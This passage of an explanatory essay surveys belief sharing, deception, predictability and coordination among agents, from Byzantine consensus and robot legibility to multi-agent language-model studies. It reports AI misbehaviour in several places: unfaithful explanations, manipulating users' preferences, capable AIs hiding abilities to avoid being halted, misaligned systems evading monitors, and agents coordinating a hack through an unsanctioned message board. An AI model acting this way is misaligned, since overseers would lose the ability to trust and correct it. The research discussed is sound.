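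A liar can also tell different listeners different things. Suppose the first of three sentinels announces where the fox is. The second hears it say "left", but the third says it heard "right". Either the first sentinel gave two answers or the third is misquoting it, and the second can't tell which. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that honest participants can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group. A group needs four participants to cope with one liar and seven to cope with two. If participants can sign messages with signatures nobody can forge, the third sentinel can't misquote the first, and honest participants can agree however many liars there are.

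As with other consensus protocols, the participants may agree on something false, such as a lie that the first sentinel tells everyone. The bound is also hard to apply to AI agents, because anyone who can run an agent can run many copies of it under different names. Copies of one model are a risk even when they are honest, because an input that deceives one may deceive all of them.

A patient deceiver can exploit a reputation system by earning trust before it lies. Reputation also depends on honest reports about who has been honest. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), agents with limited memories exchange statements about their own and each other's honesty. The simulations produced echo chambers, self-deception, a "deception symbiosis" and group opinions that stopped changing.

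Alon and colleagues try to protect agents that can't understand how they are being deceived. Their agent checks whether its partner behaves as any partner it can imagine would. If not, it stops relying on its beliefs about the partner and acts defensively, for example by leaving the game even though it loses reward by doing so. The threat of this response makes manipulation less rewarding, and it led to fairer outcomes in the two games they simulated. A deceiver that reasons more deeply than the agent can still learn to stay close enough to expected behaviour to avoid triggering the response, though this restricts how much it can take. If the agent allows too little deviation from what it expects, it will mistake honest behaviour for deception.

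Costly signals work by making lying unprofitable. For example, a source could put down a deposit that it loses if a listener catches it lying. If a successful lie is worth 20 points and listeners check one claim in four, the deposit has to be more than 80 points for lying to lose points on average, assuming the liar keeps its gain even when caught. Checking every claim would lower this threshold to 20 points, but listeners who check everything gain little from the source's reports.

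All these calculations assume that agents eventually learn whether a claim was true. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, notes that people can assess a pregnancy test's reliability by comparing its results with what happens later, but that such a comparison isn't always possible. If nobody can ever check a claim, a liar keeps both its deposit and its reputation, and listeners can judge the source only by what they already believe.

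## Should agents and people aim to be predictable to each other?

The agents that Alon and colleagues designed treat unexpected behaviour as a possible sign of manipulation, so an honest partner has a reason to behave as expected. Active inference supports a broader case for mutual predictability. If a person and a robot can each forecast the other's behaviour well, both face less surprise and neither has to keep replanning, so their joint work should go more smoothly. Whether they should aim for this depends on what they can forecast and whether one is much better at forecasting than the other.

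### Predictable, legible and transparent

Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. Its movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly tell which cup the robot is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) drew this distinction and argued that the two properties can conflict. A transparent robot shows its reasons, for example by displaying "You asked for tea, and the tea is on the right".

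Movement is predictable if it is probable given the goal, P(movement | goal). It is legible if the true goal is probable given the movement so far, P(goal | movement). Bayes' rule connects the two, as this example with invented numbers shows.

| Start of the movement | Probability if the robot wants the right cup | Probability if it wants the left cup | Observer's belief in the right cup, starting from 50% |
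| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight ahead | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| In a curve to the right | 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% |

An observer who knows the goal expects the robot to go straight. One who doesn't know it learns much more from the curve.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes the experiment, in which 432 people recruited online watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the actual path matched it on a seven-point scale. They rated the direct path 0.8 points higher on average than the curved one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Their score for speed and accuracy was 6.75 with the curved path and 5.73 with the direct one, while random guessing would have scored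 2.5.

The conflict is therefore real, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure. For HERB, the curved path matched expectations at least as well as the direct one. Five more people gave five different answers when asked how HERB would reach for the object, so a robot can hardly be predictable to everyone. One person thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

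Too much exaggeration can make a movement's goal harder to judge. In a further test, 90 people judged a dot's goal halfway through its movement. They were more accurate and more confident when the dot followed a moderate curve than when it followed a direct path or an extreme curve. The extreme curve made them more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports later work with a physical robot, in which predictable and legible movement improved performance on a joint task and increased people's trust and comfort. The thesis also extends the mathematics of legibility to deception, since a robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one suggests a false goal.

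Transparency also has a weakness, because the reasons an agent gives may not be its real ones. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned this pattern.

### What a partner needs to know

Early studies of legibility mostly had people watch a robot, but Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had participants walk towards one. Participants went back and forth along a hallway, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot's destination was obvious because a hallway has only two ends, but a pedestrian needs to know on which side the robot will pass.

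In the first study, with 45 people, participants walked more smoothly when the robot signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination, especially if it adjusted the side as they approached. They also rated the robot as more competent and less demanding. In a second study, with 45 people, legible movement helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly too, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

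A robot can also reveal what it believes about its partner. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked on robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick, and the arm infers which object the user wants and helps to reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in roughly the same direction, the user can't tell which one the arm is helping to reach. When the arm infers that the user wants the tissue, it therefore favours movements that a person would be much more likely to make when reaching for the tissue than for the cup. The user can then let go of the joystick if the arm is right, or correct it early if it is wrong. In tests with 20 people on a simulation and 15 on a real arm, users understood the robot's beliefs better and steered less.

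This is belief sharing through movement, and it avoids some of the dangers described earlier. The person who receives the message knows whether it is true, and the arm takes more control only when it is fairly confident and close to the object.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot can make its goal clear and still move unpredictably, by jittering or suddenly changing its plan. It proposes measuring predictability as the average log probability per step that a model of human expectations assigns to the robot's actual path. It also recommends that robots move more predictably as they become less certain, and that they give way or ask when movement alone can't clear up an ambiguity.

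### Modelling a partner separately

Designers can make an agent better at predicting its partner instead of making the partner more predictable. Pitliya and colleagues did this for the two foragers and the two agents that had to swap corners. Their planner keeps an agent's beliefs about itself and the world separate from its beliefs about its partner's situation and beliefs. An agent can therefore predict that its partner will walk to where the partner thinks the apple is, even if the agent knows the apple is gone.

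The agent first predicts what its partner is likely to do, given the partner's beliefs and goals. It then considers how that would change the world, evaluates its own options, and predicts what both agents would observe next. It repeats this up to three moves ahead. The agents without the planner could also see their partner, but in the swapping task they expected it to make any valid move with equal probability. They therefore gave it only a one-in-four chance of stepping from its corner into the centre, where the two collided. The planner prevented these collisions, although the agent had no specific preference for avoiding them.

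This planning soon requires a lot of computation. With nine actions each, two agents have 81 joint actions per step and about 530,000 joint sequences over three steps. A third agent raises the number of sequences to about 390 million. The planner skips unlikely branches, but Pitliya and colleagues acknowledge that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The method worked partly because the other agent was simple. If both foragers used the planner and each assumed the other was a simple apple-seeker, each would expect the other to go for the known apple, and both might leave it. The researchers have not yet tested two such agents together, or agents whose goals conflict directly.

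### Predicting when a system will fail

People who rely on an AI system often care more about whether it will get the answer right than about what it will do next. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out a research programme on how well people or other models can anticipate a system's performance and safety. They argue that predictability should take priority over performance.

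Suppose one system gets 90% of tasks right and fails without any pattern, while another gets 80% right but fails only on tasks its users can recognise in advance. In 100 tasks, the first makes 10 errors that nobody can predict. The second would make 20, but its users can give those tasks to someone else. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability of success and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. The best forecast for the first system is 0.9 every time, which scores 0.09, while users of the second can score 0 because they can tell in advance which tasks it will fail.

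A more capable system can still be hard to predict. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues found that newer language models answered more questions correctly overall but still made mistakes on easy ones, so there was no range of tasks on which users could safely rely on them. Older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while newer ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. The models tested are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the same measurements can be made on any model.

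### The value of surprise

Predictability is a weakness against an opponent. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two gaps in a fence each night. A fox that can predict the guard's choice will get in every time. If the guard chooses by tossing a coin, the fox gets in only half the time, however well it understands the guard. Game theorists call choosing at random like this a mixed strategy. The guard could even be transparent about tossing a coin and still be unpredictable. Two guards covering both gaps can share a secret random schedule, which makes them predictable to each other but not to the fox.

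What a partner can predict also matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the caring agents that cooperated whatever their partner did were easy to exploit. Tit-for-tat is just as predictable, but its partner can foresee being punished for defecting.

Demanding predictability could also suppress useful discoveries. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. The move astonished commentators and helped it win the game. A program trained to play only what people expected would not have found the move. Everyone knew AlphaGo was trying to win, however, so a system can have a predictable goal and still pursue it in surprising ways.

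An agent that only avoided surprise would also explore too little. Designers of learning systems often reward agents for reaching situations the agents can't yet predict. Expected free energy partly deals with this problem by favouring plans that bring new information.

If a person and a machine predict each other badly, one of them has to change. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn what people expect from their demonstrations, or that people could get used to how the robot moves. Familiarity helped in preliminary tests, but its benefits were severely limited, especially when the movement was unnatural. A manufacturer may still find it cheaper to let its customers adapt than to change the robot.

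### Making a partner simpler

An agent's surprise falls when its predictions improve or when the world becomes easier to predict. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, says that an active inference system without built-in preferences "would basically try to make its environment more predictable". If such a system worked with people, they would be part of the environment it would try to make more predictable.

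Kulveit doesn't work through this case, but suppose an assistant orders lunch for a woman who is equally likely to want any of eight dishes. Her choice carries 3 bits of surprise. The assistant could reduce this by learning that she likes soup on cold days, or it could offer her only two dishes, which cuts the surprise to 1 bit at most. Both make her more predictable, but only the first requires the assistant to understand her. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar argument about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). An algorithm that maximises clicks can learn what users like, but it can also change their preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict.

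*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models could develop a drive to change the world purely from being trained to predict it. A model's outputs affect what people write, and developers may train later models on that writing. If this loop becomes fast enough, training will favour outputs that make future text easier to predict, even if the model doesn't want anything. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a 2023 essay based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, imagines a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Students learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model learns it from those texts. The essay adds that wide use of such models in education could lead people to converge on much the same concepts.

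The essay calls these consequences speculative, and neither it nor the paper tests them. The spread of a good explanation is also beneficial, but the worry is that training on prediction error would reward a bad one just as much if it spread as widely. Designers could give a system a preference for keeping people's options open, but they would have to add it, much as they have to add concern for a partner's welfare.

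### When one side predicts much better

An AI system may come to predict people far better than they can predict it. Suppose a woman would pay up to 100 for a lamp that an AI seller values at 40. If the seller can forecast her limit exactly, it can ask for 99 and keep 59 of the 60 in value that the sale creates, and she will still agree because she gains 1.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses what such inequality could do to the whole relationship between people and AI. The paper is about unequal capability and bargaining power in general, but better forecasts would be one source of bargaining power. Mutualism is the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Some people hope that humans and AI will go on needing each other, so that the relationship will stay good for both whatever the AI cares about. Mohseni's argument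 against this has four premises:

1. Mutualism lasts only as long as humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. Humans are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them.
3. As AI becomes more capable, humans lose their leverage.
4. AI stays aligned only as long as misaligned variants reliably suffer sanctions, such as developers retiring them.

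The first is a definition, and the third is an assumption. Mohseni derives the other two from a model in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. A share x is worth 1 − exp(−sx) to humans, where s is how productively they can use resources. Before AI, humans had the whole unit and s was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, a fifth of the resources gives them the same payoff.

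An AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only to keep their help. If it could produce a fraction θ of its output without them, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources. In this example, once θ reaches 0.8, exchange can't keep humans above their old payoff, whatever the AI's capability.

Humans may lose out much earlier. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI, for instance because the AI outbids them for land and energy. If a tenth of the resources is enough to keep people working, and they would get even less without a deal, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give them about a tenth. Like the woman with the lamp, they will accept, even though their payoff will fall to 0.39.

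Once the AI no longer needs humans and they can't harm it, only its alignment protects them. Alignment in this model is the weight α that the AI gives to the human payoff, so it has the same role as the other-regarding weight λ in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table applies Mohseni's formulas to the example. Capability is the AI's output per unit of resources.

| Capability of the AI | Minimum α, however the two sides bargain | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
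| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The exact figures depend on the units of the two payoffs. They rise towards 1 because a more capable AI gives up more of its own output with every unit it leaves to humans. This assumes the AI's goals are insatiable. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, the last column would level off at 0.73.

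Alignment also has to survive competition between AI systems, because an aligned system gives away resources that a misaligned one keeps. If aligned systems give 20% of their resources to humans, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of what those have, misaligned systems lose only 15% on average. They lose less than aligned systems give away, so they spread.

If people would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, and so does an aligned one if it values continuing to operate. Mohseni finds that when hiding is easy enough and highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide, so tests don't reveal which systems are capable. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

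The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. Mohseni concedes that people might keep some leverage by finding new tasks that AI depends on. An AI that could achieve all its goals without taking what people have might also leave them as well off as before, though Mohseni thinks this unlikely if its goals are insatiable. The model therefore shows that mutual benefit can't replace alignment if AI stops needing people and they have no other leverage over it, but it doesn't show that the relationship will deteriorate.

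Forecasting the AI would not change that by itself. People who knew exactly when the AI would stop needing them could act on that knowledge only if they still had the power to halt its development or bind it to future terms. Mohseni recommends using that power early, because any terms people negotiate later will reflect the AI's greater strength.

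## What happens when today's AI agents share what they know?

Most results on belief sharing come from small simulated worlds with hand-written models. Most agents deployed today are language models, which have no separate arrays for likelihoods, transitions and preferences. What they have learned about the world is implicit in their weights, and they exchange text rather than probability distributions. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, attributes this gap partly to active inference itself, because its matrices take expertise to design and scale poorly to realistic environments.

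Some researchers have tried to bridge this gap by keeping the Bayesian mathematics but having agents exchange words. Wen proposes writing the whole generative model in English. Evidence about the kind of teams companies deploy comes from other studies, which don't use active inference.

### Agreeing on a word

In the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, two agents look at the same object and settle on a word for it without seeing each other's observations or models. The name comes from a standard algorithm for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. A round has four steps:

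1. Each agent observes the object and assigns it to one of its own private categories.
2. The speaker proposes a word, choosing at random according to how probable its own model makes each word.
3. As in Ochiai and colleagues' captioning experiment, the listener tests the proposal against its own evidence. It accepts the word with probability min(1, P(c | proposed word) / P(c | current word)), where c is the category it has assigned to the object. Otherwise it keeps its current word.
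4. The agents update their models and swap roles.

Suppose a sentinel on a hill and another in a yard see the same animal, which is equally likely at the outset to be a fox or a dog. The hill sentinel's observation is four times as probable if the animal is a fox as if it is a dog, while the yard sentinel's is twice as probable if it is a dog. Pooling their evidence gives odds of 4:2 in favour of a fox, or a probability of two-thirds.

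The game produces the same figure. The hill sentinel says "fox" 80% of the time it speaks. If the yard sentinel is using "dog", it accepts "fox" half the time, so it switches to "fox" in 40% of rounds. If it is using "fox", it always accepts "dog" but hears it in only 20% of rounds, so it switches back in 20%. The yard sentinel therefore ends up using "fox" two-thirds of the time. A listener that accepted everything would ignore what it had seen itself and say "fox" 80% of the time.

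The agents' common prior affects only the speaker's proposals, because the listener's test uses likelihoods. The pair therefore counts the prior once, whereas sentinels that add up their log posteriors count it once each. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) notes that the match with centralised inference holds for two agents whose observations and model parameters stay fixed. Exchanging single words is slower than sharing whole distributions, because each word conveys much less.

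The game is based on collective predictive coding, the hypothesis that a group lowers a collective free energy by adjusting both its shared symbols and its members' private models. This free energy has three parts: how badly the members predict their observations, how far their perceptions depart from what the shared word leads them to expect, and how far the choice of word departs from its prior.

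Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, try to explain how agents come to share a word. Their agents start with only a common object, rather than the common model of the world that the sentinels had. Because the object causes both agents' observations, what one perceives is evidence about what the other perceives. If objects fall into categories, the category can become the meaning of a shared word. The model leaves out any other connection between the two observations, so agents that made the same mistake for the same reason could still count it twice. The researchers also say that their model does not explain how shared goals arise.

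*Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) extends the game to include action. Its agents settle on a symbol and use it to decide what to do, and the procedure favours symbols that should lower expected free energy for both agents. The partner's interests matter here because the designers included them in the target.

Other naming games have little to do with this theory. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), simulated agents that copy the choices of four language models score points when they say the same word as their partner. They choose words based on their memory of past rounds, and the words don't describe anything, so the agents can agree on a convention but have no evidence to pool.

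### Captions and coloured circles

In *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game*, Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues (2025) had two vision-language models, which describe images in words, play a version of the game. One was trained on COCO, a set of photographs with detailed captions by human annotators, and the other on CC3M, a set of web images with looser captions. The models took turns proposing captions for the same images, and the listener learned from whichever caption it kept. In a comparison condition, the models accepted every proposed caption.

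The table shows what happened to the model trained on COCO. Higher scores are better.

| | Overlap with human captions, own dataset | Fit between caption and image, partner's dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the game | 31.6 | 0.720 |
| After accepting every caption | 9.6 | 0.705 |
| After judging each caption | 20.8 | 0.735 |

Agents that accepted every caption became better at imitating the wording of their partner's dataset, but they forgot much more of what they had known than agents that judged each caption. The agents that judged captions still forgot some of what they had known.

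In a second experiment, the researchers split COCO so that "person" was the only category both models had learned. One model's score for naming the right objects rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it judged the other model's captions, but only to 0.38 when it accepted them all. A model trained on all of COCO scored 0.53. So the game can transfer knowledge without giving either model access to the other's training data. However, these models only described pictures and had no goals that could conflict.

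Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) tested the game with people in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*. They recruited 90 participants online and analysed data from 69. Each participant worked with a computer agent to sort ten notched circles into three categories. The person saw a circle's brightness, size and notch angle. The agent received the circle's brightness and colour, so each had information the other lacked. The partners took turns proposing a label, and made 200 proposals in all.

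The researchers varied only how the computer responded to the person's proposals. They then measured how closely the computer's labels agreed with those supported by both partners' combined observations, and how accurate the labels were (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| The computer's rule | Participants | Agreement with the joint evidence | Accuracy of its labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 26 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
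| Always accept | 20 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Always reject | 23 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The Metropolis–Hastings agent agreed much more closely with the joint evidence than the agent that always rejected its partner's proposals, but this shows only that accepting some proposals is better than accepting none. Its advantage over the agent that always accepted was not statistically significant on either measure. Judging proposals should matter more when the partner is unreliable, but all the participants had instructions to cooperate.

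The participants' choices roughly followed the rule. According to the fitted model, they accepted about 20% of proposals when the rule gave a probability of zero, and about 85% when it gave a probability of one. This fits the theory, but anyone who prefers labels that match what they see would behave similarly. Okumura and colleagues say that the experiment does not establish alignment of values or goals.

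### A generative model in plain English

Wen keeps the four parts of the discrete model but writes them as sentences for a language model to reason about. The examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that involve working out the rule that transforms one grid of colours into another. Part A might state that a diagonally symmetrical pattern will have matching squares on either side of the diagonal, and part B that a rotation turns the pattern by 90 degrees. Part C might state a preference for simple solutions that pass every test, and part D that most puzzles involve geometric changes. The language model would then weigh in words how well an explanation fits against how complicated it is. It would repeat the assessment using an equivalent formula for free energy, and revise its reasoning until the two assessments agreed.

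The agents would form a hierarchy in which reports of surprises travel up and preferences travel down, starting from human values at the top. The agents at the bottom would therefore get their shared goals from those above them, not from coming to share beliefs.

Wen argues that people could oversee such a system more easily because they could read its beliefs and preferences. Wen calls the paper conceptual and only proposes experiments on ARC, so the claim is not tested there. Wen also concedes that natural language may not make a system more transparent. A written preference for simple solutions is the agent's real preference only if the agent acts on it.

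### Everyone gets the same good news

Experiments with language-model agents can still test part of the theory if they vary only what the agents know in common. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports experiments of this kind with two simulated servers. In the main test, nine agents each had one round left to finish one job. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. A had just recovered from a failure, but an outdated status report listed it as unavailable. The researchers then showed all the agents a record of a request that had succeeded at A.

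The record was correct, and nearly all agents from four of the five models acted on it by choosing A. This left B idle, and the groups finished about six jobs when they could have finished eight. Even a selfish agent would have done better to switch to B, where it was certain to succeed, than to stay at A, where it had a two-in-three chance. Agents choosing independently could have averaged 7.4 jobs if each had picked A with a probability of 0.74. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9 jobs.

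Sharing the record could still help a great deal. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol agents finished 2.1 jobs without the shared record and 6.0 with it. The agents lacked a way to divide the work among themselves, as did the robots that had identical maps and all headed for the same place.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. When the numbers within a group differed, Sol and Gemini groups both averaged 7.25 jobs. When all members of a group had the same number, they averaged 5.1 and 5.5 respectively. The overall share of agents choosing A was almost the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from agents in the same group choosing differently. The numbers made little or no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

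These agents don't compute free energy, but the result is relevant to what shared beliefs can achieve. The agents had the same correct evidence and no reason to mislead each other, yet they needed something they didn't share in order to coordinate. But crowding is harmless when there is room for everyone. With only six jobs left, or with one more round, Haiku and Luna groups lost nothing when every agent chose A.

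### An agent for every user

In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen compared a single coordinator acting for several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The coordinator generally did better across 77 scenarios in four settings.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams achieved 30% if their agents could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. The share of agents that did anything also fell from 66% to 10% as teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16.

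Sending information did not ensure that the right agent used it. When personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the order had been sent the relevant request in 94–99% of cases, but had received it in time in only 47–67%. When failed cases were rerun with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule. *OrchBench* (2026), a benchmark that simulates plans for dividing work among agents, similarly found that preserving information across dependent tasks mattered more than the number of agents.

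Agents at a simulated clinic often received the information they needed but still failed to act on it. Callers needed urgent appointments on a day that was fully booked. In the scenarios where facts came in over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients in time, and for 80% of those patients, some agent eventually had all the facts. The teams' success rate across all scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when they received instructions to book patients that day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator's success rate without these instructions was 84.3%.

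The last setting comes closest to a test of shared plans. Four users each wanted a code change in a software release, but there wasn't time for all of them. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 92%. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a team lead announced at the start which change to drop, teams reached 97%. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the order but no lead. The order determined whose request to drop, which the agents could not have worked out just by agreeing on the facts.

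Most of these results don't isolate the effect of belief sharing, because a coordinator and a team differ in what they know and also in who acts, when they act and whose interests they serve.

### Nobody's job to check

Agents with a common goal can also behave worse as a team than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to compromise.

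Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. But when the task was to build a news recommender, and misinformation attracted the most views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

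The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients and try to fix it. Across all models, single agents led teams by an average of 24 points, and by 4 once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. This explanation worked much less well for the news recommender.

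Group chat and peer review did not reliably close the gap. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety usually helped. A written safety specification alone had a smaller, less consistent effect, and using both worked most reliably. They seem to work differently, since the safety lead made testing and repairs more likely, while the specification made agents more cautious without changing how often they tested.

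The study shows that agents running on the same model, with the same stated goals and a common workspace, can still act differently as a team than one of them would alone. It doesn't test belief sharing directly, because it did not measure what the agents believed, and it covers only Claude models.

AI agents can also use communication to pursue aims that nobody approved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents coordinated a hack through an unsanctioned message board.
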